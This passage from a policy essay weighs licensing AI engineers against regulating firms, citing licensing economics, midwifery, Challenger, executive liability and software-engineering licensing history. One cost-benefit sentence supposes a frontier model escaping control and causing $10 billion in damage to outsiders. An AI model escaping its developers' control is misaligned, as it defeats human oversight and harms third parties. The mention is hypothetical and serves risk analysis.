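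American lawmakers have mostly chosen to regulate firms rather than individuals. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. At the end of September 2026, the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), they promised internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety, while Congress was considering compulsory requirements for frontier companies.

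The accord appears to be the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026) discusses in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. None of the three promises Tsetis lists would give an individual engineer the power to stop a release.

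### Licences and incumbents

Opponents of all licences argue first that a licence takes time and money to get, so fewer people enter the occupation and those already in it can charge more. Alexander Acosta, then US Labor Secretary, and Dennis Daugaard, then governor of South Dakota, wrote in 2018 that overly burdensome requirements "weaken competition without benefiting the public".

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tested this by comparing occupations that some states license and others do not. For instance, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not. They used a large federal survey to calculate the share of each occupation's workers who held a licence in each state. They then checked whether pay and employment differed where that share was unusually high for both the state and the occupation.

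One study's main estimate is that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 per cent and cuts employment by 29 per cent. The wage result held up well in the study's checks, but the estimated fall in employment shrank to about 8 per cent and lost statistical significance when the study compared only similar occupations within the same state.

Kleiner and Soltas also estimated the effect on an occupation's surplus, the total benefit that workers and customers get from trading its services. Licensing reduced it by about 12 per cent, with workers bearing about 70 per cent of the loss and customers the rest. Workers lose because higher pay makes up for only 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. Customers value licensed work more, but that offsets only 80 per cent of the price increase. If the law exempts people already in the occupation, they get the higher pay without the training,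 which helps to explain why they often support licensing.

A frontier developer that spends billions on computing could easily afford to pay licensed staff 15 per cent more, but losing staff would hurt it more than the higher wages. In the study, employment fell by about 50 per cent among the quarter of workers from groups that change occupation most often, and hardly changed among the less mobile half of workers. AI companies recruit many people from physics, mathematics and computer security, and a licence that took a year to get might put off those unsure of staying in the field.

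The study offers much less evidence about the benefits of an AI licence. Kleiner and Soltas assume that bad work harms only the customer, while the case for licensing AI work rests mainly on harm to other people. They also warn that their main results do not cover occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, or those that no state licenses. In an extension of their model to the universally licensed occupations, licensing made people better off.

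As a rough calculation, suppose that licensing 1,000 people who approve frontier models cost $100,000 a year each, or $100 million altogether. If an escaped model would do $10 billion of damage to outsiders, the licence would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of an escape by one percentage point, but no study has measured whether a licence could reduce the chance by that much.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

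Better evidence on harm comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states began requiring midwives to be licensed. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses death records from before and after the change in 18 of them. It compares the trend in maternal deaths in those states with the trend elsewhere, allowing for differences in population, other health laws, and the quality of water and milk.

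Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, when about 650 women died for every 100,000 births. Midwives attended perhaps 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so deaths among their own patients may have fallen by about 18 per cent. A general improvement in hygiene would probably also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth, but Anderson and colleagues found no such reduction.

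Mississippi licensed midwives without an examination, judging them on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California required a midwifery diploma and an examination. Deaths fell by about 5 per cent even in states that required only basic instruction. The fall seemed larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, but the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore supports licensing but doesn't show which kind of test works best.

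The history of midwife licensing gives critics of licensing some support. Doctors led the campaign against midwives, many of whom were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery, yet studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Still, a licence can evidently save lives even when competitors promote it for selfish reasons.

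Other licences have done less for the public. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of US Air Force recruits, which found that those from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the rest. There was also some evidence that basic dental work cost more in those states.

AI work resembles midwifery before licensing in that no rules yet govern individuals. But a midwife at a home birth usually had sole responsibility for the mother, whereas dozens of people share responsibility for a frontier model. Much of what a midwife needed to learn was simple, such as keeping her hands clean and calling a doctor in time, while some of the dangers of a frontier model have no known remedy. Maternal deaths were also common enough for a fall in the death rate to be measured. If a licence cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 7 per cent, nobody could detect the difference in the records.

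### Whether a licence lets an employee refuse

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes developers who discover that a recruitment tool discriminates against minorities. They tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Society would be better off if every developer refused to continue, but each risks losing their job by refusing.

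Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI, so that anyone who replaced a developer would have to follow the same professional code. Sharma makes much the same argument for licensing AI engineers. Strümke and colleagues take medicine as their model, though they concede that professional codes may have less effect than they hope.

Critics reply that employed engineers rarely control the decision. An engineer can refuse to do her own part, but a manager or a board usually decides whether to release the product, and neither would need an engineer's licence. The same code can also leave room for disagreement. Suppose that ten licensed engineers at a firm could sign an approval, and that each would independently refuse with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that all ten refuse is

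0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

so a determined manager would find a signature about two times in three. If each engineer would refuse with a probability of 99 per cent, all ten would refuse about 90 per cent of the time.

A licence therefore protects a refusal best when the code forbids something so plainly that hardly anyone would sign off on it. It would help an engineer whose manager told her to forge a test result. It would do less for the engineer in the approval case, because her firm's procedure allows a waiver and a colleague could honestly disagree with her.

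### The industrial exemption

Every American state licenses engineers, but most have an "industrial exemption" for those who work for a manufacturer on its own products. An engineer who designs brakes for a car company usually needs no licence, while one who designs a bridge for the public must put a personal seal on the plans. By a common estimate, about four in five American engineers are unlicensed. The usual justification for the exemption is that the company already answers for its products to the courts and federal regulators.

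State legislatures have thus largely agreed with those who would regulate the firm. That does not prove them right, since manufacturers had their own reasons to want the exemption. But frontier developers work on their own products, so an AI licensing law copied from engineering with the exemption intact would miss most of the people it was meant to cover.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how a manufacturer can bypass an employee's refusal. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA officials objected, and four Thiokol managers overruled the engineers. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A vice-president in Utah, Joseph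 Kilminster, signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Critics would expect this, but NASA did not require a licensed engineer's signature, so the case does not show what such a rule would do. It might have made Kilminster hesitate, or left him without the authority to sign. But Robert Lund, one of the four managers, was in charge of engineering and could probably have qualified for a licence. He first supported his engineers, then changed his mind during a break of about half an hour, after a superior told him to think like a manager.

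### When licensed doctors refused

In February 2006 California planned to execute Michael Morales, a convicted murderer. A federal judge worried that Morales might be conscious when the painful drugs took effect, and let the state either have a medical expert confirm that he was unconscious or use a single anaesthetic drug. The state recruited two anaesthetists, but they withdrew on the night when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The state then chose the single drug, and the judge ordered that someone licensed to give intravenous drugs must inject it. Officials could not find anyone in time and called off the execution. California has not executed anyone since, though other court cases and a later governor's moratorium are also responsible.

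This is close to what Strümke and colleagues predict. The state needed a licensed person for a particular act, medical associations had plainly told their members not to take part, and no replacement came forward. The judge's order was essential because it meant a professional's refusal could stop the execution. Other states have carried out executions with staff who had no medical licence, or with doctors who ignored the associations' guidance.

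The law can also override a professional code. North Carolina's medical board announced in 2007 that it might discipline doctors who took part in executions. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board could not, because a statute required a doctor to be present at them.

The San Quentin doctors also had less to lose than most employees, because they had other work and could leave without risking their careers. An AI engineer who refused her employer might lose her salary and her shares. Their case therefore supports a narrow version of the argument for refusal. A law could name the acts that need a licensed signature, and a code could state when nobody may sign. Without both, a manager could bypass the engineer, as Thiokol's managers bypassed McDonald.

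### Personal liability for executives

Another way to prevent this is to hold the people who overrule engineers personally responsible. Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, thinks that large AI companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. He writes from experience that personal exposure makes executives worry about risks missing from the safety checklist and want to hear about problems early. He would punish those who knowingly released a seriously dangerous system, ignored or underfunded their safety staff, or hid problems from regulators and the public. He does not say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

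American food and drug law already goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning to others, but the Court held that his authority to prevent or correct the problem was enough to convict him. He was fined only $250, but after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an egg producer were each sentenced to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016.

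Liability based on what an executive knew, as Tsetis proposes, gives executives a reason to avoid learning about risks, or at least to keep warnings out of writing. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar concern about laws that would apply only once a developer had found a dangerous property in its model, because developers might stop looking. The *Park* rule avoids this problem by basing liability on authority instead of knowledge. But food companies know how to keep rats out of a warehouse, while an AI executive may face a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent. A law for AI could require certain tests and hold executives liable if they failed to order them.

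This kind of liability would apply to the person who set the launch date in the approval case, and it would need no examination or new licensing board. Britain's regime for senior bankers already attaches such duties to named posts. But the penalty comes after the harm, and the threat of it does not make anyone more competent. An insurer or the company may also pay a fine for the individual, who would still have to serve any prison sentence.

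Executive liability could also strengthen an engineer's refusal. If she recorded her reasons for withholding approval, the record would help prove that her superiors knew of the danger. They could still overrule her, but at their own risk. This would require only a rule that the firm must keep her objection and show it to whoever makes the final decision, and she would not need a licence.

### What would settle the dispute

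Much of the disagreement is about what happens after an engineer refuses to approve work, and firms could record that. For each refusal, they could note who made the next decision and whether the work went ahead unchanged. If refusals usually led to a delay or a safer design, engineers would have influence that a licence might strengthen. If managers usually got someone else to approve the work, the law should bind the managers or the firm. A regulator would probably have to collect these records in confidence. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, but these will cover warnings rather than refusals.

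Researchers could test the effect of licensing individuals in gas engineering. In September 2018 a badly planned pipe replacement sent high-pressure gas into homes north of Boston. The fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. No licensed engineer had sealed the plans, because Massachusetts exempted gas companies' work. The state ended that exemption within months, while some others kept theirs. Researchers could compare these states much as Anderson and colleagues compared states with and without midwife licences. Explosions are rare, so they would learn more by counting the plans that licensed engineers rejected or changed, and checking whether the companies went ahead anyway.

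A state could test whether licensing protects incumbents by introducing a licence for one role, such as approving frontier releases, at some firms before others. It could then compare pay, vacancies, new recruits' backgrounds, refusals and near misses across the firms. If pay rose and fewer newcomers qualified while refusals and near misses stayed the same, the licence would be protecting the people who already had it. With so few frontier developers, one unusual firm could distort the result, so the trial would have to run for several years.

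## Which test best predicts later harm

Supporters of character, technique and judgement all expect their preferred check to keep dangerous people out of the work. Researchers can test this by comparing people's results at entry with their conduct years later. They have done this mainly for doctors and lawyers, whose schools and regulators keep records for decades. No comparable study of AI engineers appears to exist.

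In these studies, examination marks, especially in practical examinations, and repeated bad conduct that supervisors witnessed both predict later trouble moderately well. Applicants' own answers about their past predict very little. None of these checks is accurate enough for a board to refuse someone a licence on that basis alone, because serious misconduct is rare and even a good check flags far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

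### Observed conduct and declared character

*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 American doctors whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 who had no disciplinary record. All had graduated from one of three medical schools. The researchers read the doctors' student files without knowing who had later been disciplined, and looked for criticisms of behaviour, such as missing clinics or not following up on a patient's care.

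Significant criticisms appeared in the files of 39 per cent of the disciplined doctors and 19 per cent of the others. With sex, specialty, admission-test scores and failed courses taken into account, students with such criticisms had about three times the odds of later discipline (confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School* (2004), an earlier pilot on graduates of one of the schools, found almost the same percentages, 38 and 19.

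After allowing for other factors, the researchers found that students with one or two references to irresponsible behaviour in their files were no more likely than others to face discipline. Those with three or more had 8.5 times the odds. Only 24 doctors were in that group, 20 of them disciplined, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 40. Still, the pattern fits Epstein's argument that traits show in behaviour over many occasions. It also suggests that a board should worry less about a single bad episode than character committees often do.

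The evidence on lawyers is much less encouraging. Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, compared the disclosures of 1,343 applicants to the Connecticut bar with their later disciplinary records. The lawyers had joined the bar between 1989 and 1992, according to LSAC's *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, so the researchers could look back over about two decades. Some answers were associated with a higher risk of discipline, but their predictive power was "extremely low", and several predicted minor discipline better than serious discipline. Levin (2014), in *Rethinking the Character and Fitness Inquiry*, thinks it highly unlikely that a board would refuse anyone over such a small increase in risk.

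Even this weak link may have little to do with character. Levin and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from people's later careers. For example, a graduate with large debts might end up practising alone, with no colleague to catch a missed deadline and with clients who complain directly to the bar.

The medical teachers recorded what they saw over several years, as students did work much like their future jobs. The bar's file consisted largely of what applicants reported about their own lives, much of it unrelated to legal work. That may explain why the teachers' records predicted discipline and the bar's file hardly did. But the two studies cover different professions, and nobody seems to have compared both kinds of evidence on the same people.

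Records of observed conduct also depend on who keeps them. *Impact of Medical Student Disciplinary Actions on the United States National Resident Match* describes wide variation in how American medical schools use formal discipline, and schools may leave a penalty out of a student's reference if the student has since corrected the problem. A clean file from a lenient school therefore means less than one from a strict school. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards require applicants to report any discipline during their training and sign a waiver, so that the board can verify the answer rather than rely on the applicant's declaration alone.

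### Examination marks

In the study by Papadakis and colleagues, low admission-test scores and failed courses in the first two years also predicted discipline, but less strongly than unprofessional behaviour did. The researchers estimated that, if all three factors caused discipline, unprofessional behaviour could account for 26 per cent of it, failed early courses for 7 per cent and low admission scores for 1 per cent.

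That comparison favours character, because boards had disciplined these doctors mainly for misconduct, which an anatomy exam is unlikely to predict. Of the 740 violations, 74 per cent involved unprofessional behaviour, such as drug or alcohol use, crime or fraud, and only 6 per cent involved incompetence or ill health.

Patient deaths are a fairer test of technique. Norcini and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied about 61,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure under doctors who had trained abroad. Patients' risk of dying was about 4 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in the doctor's score on the American licensing examination. USMLE's *New Study* (2023), a notice from the body that runs the examination, reports that a later study found a similar link in nearly 200,000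 hospital stays under doctors trained in the United States as well as abroad.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the later data with a method that separates the effects of doctors and hospitals. The data covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, and about 2.7 per cent of the patients died in hospital. After the researchers allowed for differences such as age and other illnesses, the odds of death were 6 per cent lower for each standard deviation in the doctor's score, with a margin of error from 1 to 11 per cent. For average patients, that means about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000. The researchers worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the examination and has an interest in the result. They also could not rule out that better-scoring doctors differ in some other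 way that saves lives.

Whether bar examination results predict discipline is disputed. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (2019), written while California was considering a lower pass mark, the law professors Robert Anderson and Derek Muller found that Californian lawyers with weaker results were more likely to be disciplined or lose their licences. They predicted that a lower pass mark would admit more lawyers likely to be disciplined. But they did not have individual lawyers' marks and had to estimate performance from public data. They described the predictive power of exam performance as modest and asked the State Bar to check their result against its own records.

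Mitchel Winick and other critics compared American states instead, in *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020), and found that those with higher pass marks did not have less discipline. That doesn't refute Anderson and Muller, because states also differ in how readily they investigate lawyers. A strict state might set a high pass mark and also punish more misconduct, which would hide any benefit of the examination.

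In *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (2023), Jason Scott and colleagues compared new Nevada lawyers' bar exam marks with ratings of their effectiveness by supervisors, peers and judges, and found little relationship. The study included only lawyers who had been admitted to practise, which makes any link harder to detect, and the ratings are a rough measure of competence. But if the exam sharply separated good lawyers from bad ones, the study should probably still have found some sign of it.

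### Practical examinations and tests of judgement

The best evidence on practical examinations comes from Britain. In *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018) matched tens of thousands of doctors' examination marks with sanctions by the General Medical Council, which range from a warning to removal from the register. Future general practitioners sit a knowledge paper and a practical examination in which actors play 13 patients.

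In a randomly chosen pair of doctors, one with a sanction and one without, the sanctioned doctor had the lower practical mark about 71 per cent of the time and the lower knowledge mark about 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When Wakeford and colleagues considered both marks together, a practical mark one standard deviation higher was associated with 43 per cent lower odds of a sanction, compared with 26 per cent for the knowledge mark. They found the same pattern in the examinations for hospital physicians.

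Sanctions became rarer as marks rose across the whole scale, so doctors with excellent marks had fewer than doctors with good ones. The data therefore show no natural pass mark, and any board that sets one is choosing how much risk to accept.

Wakeford and colleagues think one possible reason an examination predicts misconduct is that mastering medicine and behaving well draw on similar psychological processes. This gives some support to Macaulay's belief that hard study is evidence of character. Another possible reason is that doctors with weak skills make more mistakes and attract more complaints. The register does not give detailed reasons for sanctions, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

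Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) studied 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, about 17 per cent had received at least one complaint that the regulator thought justified enough to keep on file. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower for communication with patients had 38 per cent more of these complaints. The communication score added information that the written examination had missed. *Sex differences in medico-legal action against doctors*, a review that includes the study, classifies the study's outcome as referral to a regulator, which is a much lower threshold than a sanction.

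Filip Lievens and Paul Sackett (2012) followed 723 Belgian medical students who had taken a situational judgement test at admission, in which they watched videos of doctors with patients and chose the best response. Their scores correlated at about 0.2 with ratings of how they dealt with patients, both in internships seven years later and, for those who became general practitioners, in their jobs nine years later. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, but that is respectable for a short test taken seven to nine years earlier.

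These studies are weak evidence about the kind of judgement that matters for AI. Communicating well with patients is partly a matter of good manners, and examiners can mark much of a clinical examination against known right answers. None of the researchers looked at whether candidates later made good decisions in cases where experts disagreed. Judgement may predict harm better than anything else a licence could test, but nobody has measured it well enough to find out.

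### How many people a check would flag

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants for an AI licence would go on to commit serious misconduct. A check catches 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It flags

0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 980 = 12 + 98 = 110 people

Only 12 of the 110 applicants flagged, or about 11 per cent, are future offenders. The other eight future offenders pass, along with 882 harmless applicants. If the board refused everyone flagged, the share of future offenders among licence holders would fall from 2 per cent to 0.9 per cent. It would also deny 98 harmless applicants their chance of a career.

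Most flagged applicants are harmless because there are 49 harmless applicants for every dangerous one. For half of those flagged to be dangerous, the check would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1.2 per cent of harmless applicants. The problem gets worse as misconduct gets rarer. If only two applicants in 1,000 were dangerous, the check, with its actual error rates, would flag about 101 people for every dangerous applicant it caught.

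Most checks that researchers have studied are less accurate than this invented one. The table shows roughly how they would perform on the same 1,000 applicants. The last row assumes that marks follow a normal distribution and that the board sets a cut-off low enough to flag only 10 per cent of harmless people.

| Check | People flagged | True cases among them | Share who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
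| The invented check | 110 | 12 | 11% |
| Any significant unprofessional behaviour at medical school, from Papadakis and colleagues | 196 | 8 | 4% |
| Repeated irresponsibility at medical school, from Papadakis and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Low marks in the British practical examination, from Wakeford and colleagues | 105 | 7 | 6% |

Repeated irresponsibility is the most reliable warning sign, but it misses about 18 of the 20 dangerous applicants. The broader checks catch more of them but wrongly flag many more people.

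Neither observed conduct nor the practical examination clearly predicts later harm better. The medical-school files flagged 39 per cent of the disciplined doctors and 19 per cent of the others. With a cut-off that also flagged 19 per cent of the others, the British practical examination would have caught about 48 per cent. Part of that advantage comes from differences between groups, such as doctors trained in Britain and those trained abroad. Among doctors of the same sex and background, the examination would have caught about 37 per cent.

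A board could also use both supervisors' ratings and examinations. In 2008 Papadakis and colleagues published a study of more than 66,000 American doctors who had trained in internal medicine. Those whose supervisors had rated their professionalism as low had about 1.7 times the risk of later discipline. Low marks in the certification examination also predicted discipline, and the two measures together predicted it better than either did alone.

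A flag is a better reason to investigate an applicant than to refuse one. Suppose the board gives the 110 flagged applicants a second check that catches 80 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the two checks make independent mistakes, about 19 people will fail both, and about half of them will be dangerous. The board could also admit all 110 to a longer period of supervised practice, which would delay the 98 harmless applicants without ending their careers.

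Prediction alone cannot justify a check. On the British medical register, men's odds of being sanctioned are about 2.7 times women's, according to Wakeford and colleagues. That link is nearly as strong as the one between bad conduct at medical school and later discipline, though the American study found no such difference between the sexes. A board that cared only about prediction might refuse to license men. In *Dent*, the Supreme Court limited licensing requirements to qualifications people can attain by study. That limit rules out refusing men, and it applies equally to any AI credential that happens to track sex, nationality or family wealth.

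### What the studies miss

Researchers can follow only the people a board lets in. Suppose examination marks correlate at 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, but the board admits only the top half. Among those it admits, the correlation will be about 0.33, because the weakest candidates are missing. Studies of licensed people therefore tend to understate how well an examination predicts performance.

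This defence is weaker for character checks. Rhode found that American bar authorities refused very few applicants on character grounds, so their absence from the data probably explains little of the poor result in Connecticut. Some people with serious convictions may never have applied, though, and we cannot tell from the study how they would have behaved.

An accurate check can also look useless if a board acts on its results. If the board supervises the people it flags and the supervision prevents misconduct, their later records will look like everyone else's. A researcher who did not know about the supervision would conclude that the flag had predicted nothing.

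Complaints and sanctions are poor measures of harm. *Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* reports that about 2.5 per cent of British doctors were referred to the General Medical Council in 2009, and that around half of these referrals turned out to be minor or insignificant. Patients may complain about a doctor who is rude but harmless, and may never notice the dangerous mistakes of one who is charming. Of the studies described here, only those on hospital deaths measured injury to patients directly. Those studies tested only technique, and nobody has shown that a record of good conduct at medical school saves lives.

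Discipline also tends to come late in a doctor's career. On the British register, 0.5 per cent of doctors in their first decade after graduation had a sanction, compared with 3.1 per cent of those in their fifth. A study that stops after five years will miss most of the misconduct, but if it runs for 30, examiners will have long since replaced the test it set out to evaluate. Papadakis and colleagues published in 2005, but more than half of the doctors they studied had graduated in the 1970s.

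### From medicine and law to AI

The finding on repeated irresponsibility probably applies best to AI, because it does not depend on medical knowledge. An engineer who keeps leaving safety checks unfinished may well do the same in her next job. But medical schools had watched each student for several years and recorded what they saw. AI firms would have to record the same specific acts, such as skipping a required check or altering a result, before their records could predict anything.

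The Connecticut study is a reason not to copy the bar's questionnaire. An AI board that used it would collect a lot of private information but probably learn little about who would hide a failed test.

The evidence on examinations supports practical tests that resemble the job, since in Britain these predicted later harm somewhat better than knowledge papers did. The size of the effect may be quite different in AI. A hospital doctor treats hundreds of patients a year, so a small difference in skill adds up to a measurable number of deaths, whereas an engineer at a frontier developer may approve only a handful of important runs.

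Even in medicine, the individual may matter less than the institution. Abulela and colleagues estimated that differences between doctors accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in patients' chance of dying, and differences between hospitals for about 12 per cent. These figures are not adjusted for some doctors and hospitals treating sicker patients. They still give some support to regulating AI firms first, because even a perfect test of individuals could not reduce the larger share of variation, which is between institutions.

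### Data that would settle the matter

The only way to learn how people who fail a test would do in the job is to let some of them work. In 2020 California lowered the pass mark for its bar examination from 1440 to 1390 out of 2,000. It then let people who had scored between the two marks in earlier years qualify as lawyers after 300 hours of supervised practice. Researchers could compare their disciplinary records with those of lawyers who had narrowly passed under the old mark. If the records are similar after ten or fifteen years, the higher mark was not protecting the public much. If the lower scorers have worse records, Anderson and Muller were right to worry.

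An AI board could plan such a comparison from the start. For the first few years, it could give every applicant a practical test, a set of judgement exercises and a structured check of past conduct at work, then seal the scores. It would refuse only people with a disqualifying fact on their record and admit everyone else to supervised practice. Reviewers who did not know the scores would later inspect a random sample of each engineer's decisions, so the outcome would not depend on who complained. The board would knowingly let some people with poor scores do sensitive work, which would be acceptable only if a supervisor could reverse their decisions before anything ran.

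The main obstacle is sample size. If 2 per cent of engineers commit serious misconduct, a study of 2,000 engineers will include about 40 cases. A check that actually catches 60 per cent of them could appear to catch from about 45 to 75 per cent. To narrow that range to 5 points either side, the researchers would need about 370 cases, which means studying more than 18,000 engineers. That is far more than are likely to approve frontier models.

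Researchers would have to count more common failures instead. If one engineer in five skipped a required check at least once in two years, 2,000 engineers would supply 400 cases, enough to compare the tests fairly precisely. But an engineer who skips a check because she is busy may be very different from one who hides a dangerous result, so a test that is good at finding the first could be no use for finding the second. The board would need to keep the sealed scores for many years and compare them with any serious cases that occurred.

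## Whether AI work has a settled technique to examine

An examiner can mark an answer wrong only if specialists largely agree on the right one. The American medical licensing examination draws on a large body of agreed knowledge, which helps to explain why doctors' scores are related to their patients' survival. AI engineers may not yet agree on enough to set an examination. American software engineers began arguing over the same question about their own field in 1998, and their national licensing examination lasted only six years.

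### The American licence for software engineers

In June 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineering as a separate branch of engineering. Its licensing board wanted help with an examination from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association. The two had been working together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. A contributor to the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, recalled that both agreed at first to help write the examination.

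The ACM soon changed its mind. In a motion of May 1999, reproduced in the ACM's own account, also in Communications of the ACM, its council called licensing "premature" and ineffective against poor software. *Not Now, Not Like This*, another article in the magazine, gives the reasons. Texas officials had told an ACM panel that they wanted to protect the public, but the panel agreed that nobody knew how to devise a test to identify people who would never write a dangerous program. Programmers also had no equivalent of building codes.

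The panel also noticed that the Texas scheme covered consultants but not employees of the companies that made safety-critical systems. This industrial exemption meant the licence would probably do little for safety. Some members still wanted to help, either because they thought licensing was inevitable or hoped it would make the field mature. The majority feared that the ACM's involvement would persuade people that experts knew how to guarantee safe software.

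In June 2000 the ACM left the joint committee. By then it also objected to what the examinations would cover. A software engineer could get a licence only as a Professional Engineer, which meant studying subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Like the histology required of Maryland barbers, these subjects had little to do with the work.

The objection to thermodynamics was sound, but the ACM's demand for a guarantee of safety was too strict. No examination can show that a doctor will never harm a patient, but medical licensing is still useful if it excludes some of the worst candidates. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, one reader complained that the society was behaving like a doctor who refuses to help treat an unknown disease.

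Two professors at Rice University in Houston were sceptical when Texas began licensing software engineers, partly because they expected licensing to freeze university courses while the subject was still changing. Four years later, in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, they reported "practically no effect, either positive or negative", and said that no student had asked them about a licence.

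Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, but there was no software engineering exam, so candidates had to take one in another branch of engineering. Engineering societies and the Texas board then developed a software exam with NCEES, the council that runs America's engineering licensing exams. It was available from 2013 and had 81 candidates in its first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), a report by NSPE, a society of licensed engineers. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. It held the last software exam in April 2019.

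Tim Miller, who ran the examinations, told NSPE that it is hard to attract candidates if state boards do not regulate the work. He and his colleagues had also looked at how many software graduates took the examination in engineering fundamentals, which candidates had to pass first. IEEE-USA considered that examination an obstacle because many competent software engineers had not studied what it covered.

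Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, thinks this history "paints a bleak picture" for licensing AI developers. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) with Sharma's proposal in mind. He saw its appeal but doubted it was feasible.

The low number of candidates is poor evidence that software engineering had no technique to examine. NCEES and its partners were able to write an exam, but hardly anyone took it because few people needed the licence. A voluntary exam for AI engineers could easily fail for the same reason, whereas a law requiring a licence to approve frontier releases would create demand for one.

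### Canada's regulators

Each Canadian province regulates its own engineers, and the regulators generally treat software engineering as a branch of the profession. A graduate of an accredited engineering course usually needs about four years of suitable experience and a pass in an examination on law and ethics, but does not take a national examination in software. The regulators rely on the graduate's university and supervisors to vouch for their technique, so they can license software engineers without settling what a technical examination should contain.

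Much of the conflict has been over the job title. In the late 1990s Memorial University of Newfoundland offered a software engineering degree outside its engineering faculty, and the national engineers' council sued. ITBusiness.ca's *Who are you calling a software engineer?* reports that the university gave up the name, but the council kept objecting to its use by unlicensed people in industry. In 2023 an Alberta court ruled that employees of Jobber, a software company, could call themselves software engineers without a licence, and the province then changed its law to allow this.

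A programmer elsewhere in Canada can often avoid such disputes by calling herself a developer. Because companies can easily change job titles, a province that wanted to license AI engineers would have to define the acts that need a licence, such as signing off on a software release. No study appears to have tested whether licensing makes Canadian software safer than American software.

### Whether a profession needs standards first

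The ACM's panel argued about whether licensing should come at the beginning or the end of a field's development. Two law professors now disagree on much the same question about AI.

Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) discusses the customary standard of care, under which courts defer to a profession's accepted practice, as Sharma wants them to do for AI engineers. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury instead decides what care was reasonable and may find that a whole industry has been careless. Choi would reserve the customary standard for work where uncertain science requires practitioners to use judgement, some bad results are unavoidable, and society cannot do without the service.

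On this view, unsettled science is a reason to give a field a professional standard. Choi thinks software developers qualify for one but finds AI "a closer question", partly because AI practice may become settled enough for a jury to apply ordinary reasonable care. He also thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI, a point that has weakened as more businesses have come to rely on it. He preferred strict liability for the time being, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, as early airlines did.

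Choi expects more agreement in AI than in ordinary software because the two fail differently. A girder that can bear 50 tonnes and 60 tonnes can almost certainly bear 55, but a program may work on inputs of 50 and 60 and crash on 55. A tester must therefore try every path through the code to rule out errors. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.1 billion. A computer that tried a million paths a second would finish in 18 minutes, but with 60 choices it would take about 36,500 years.

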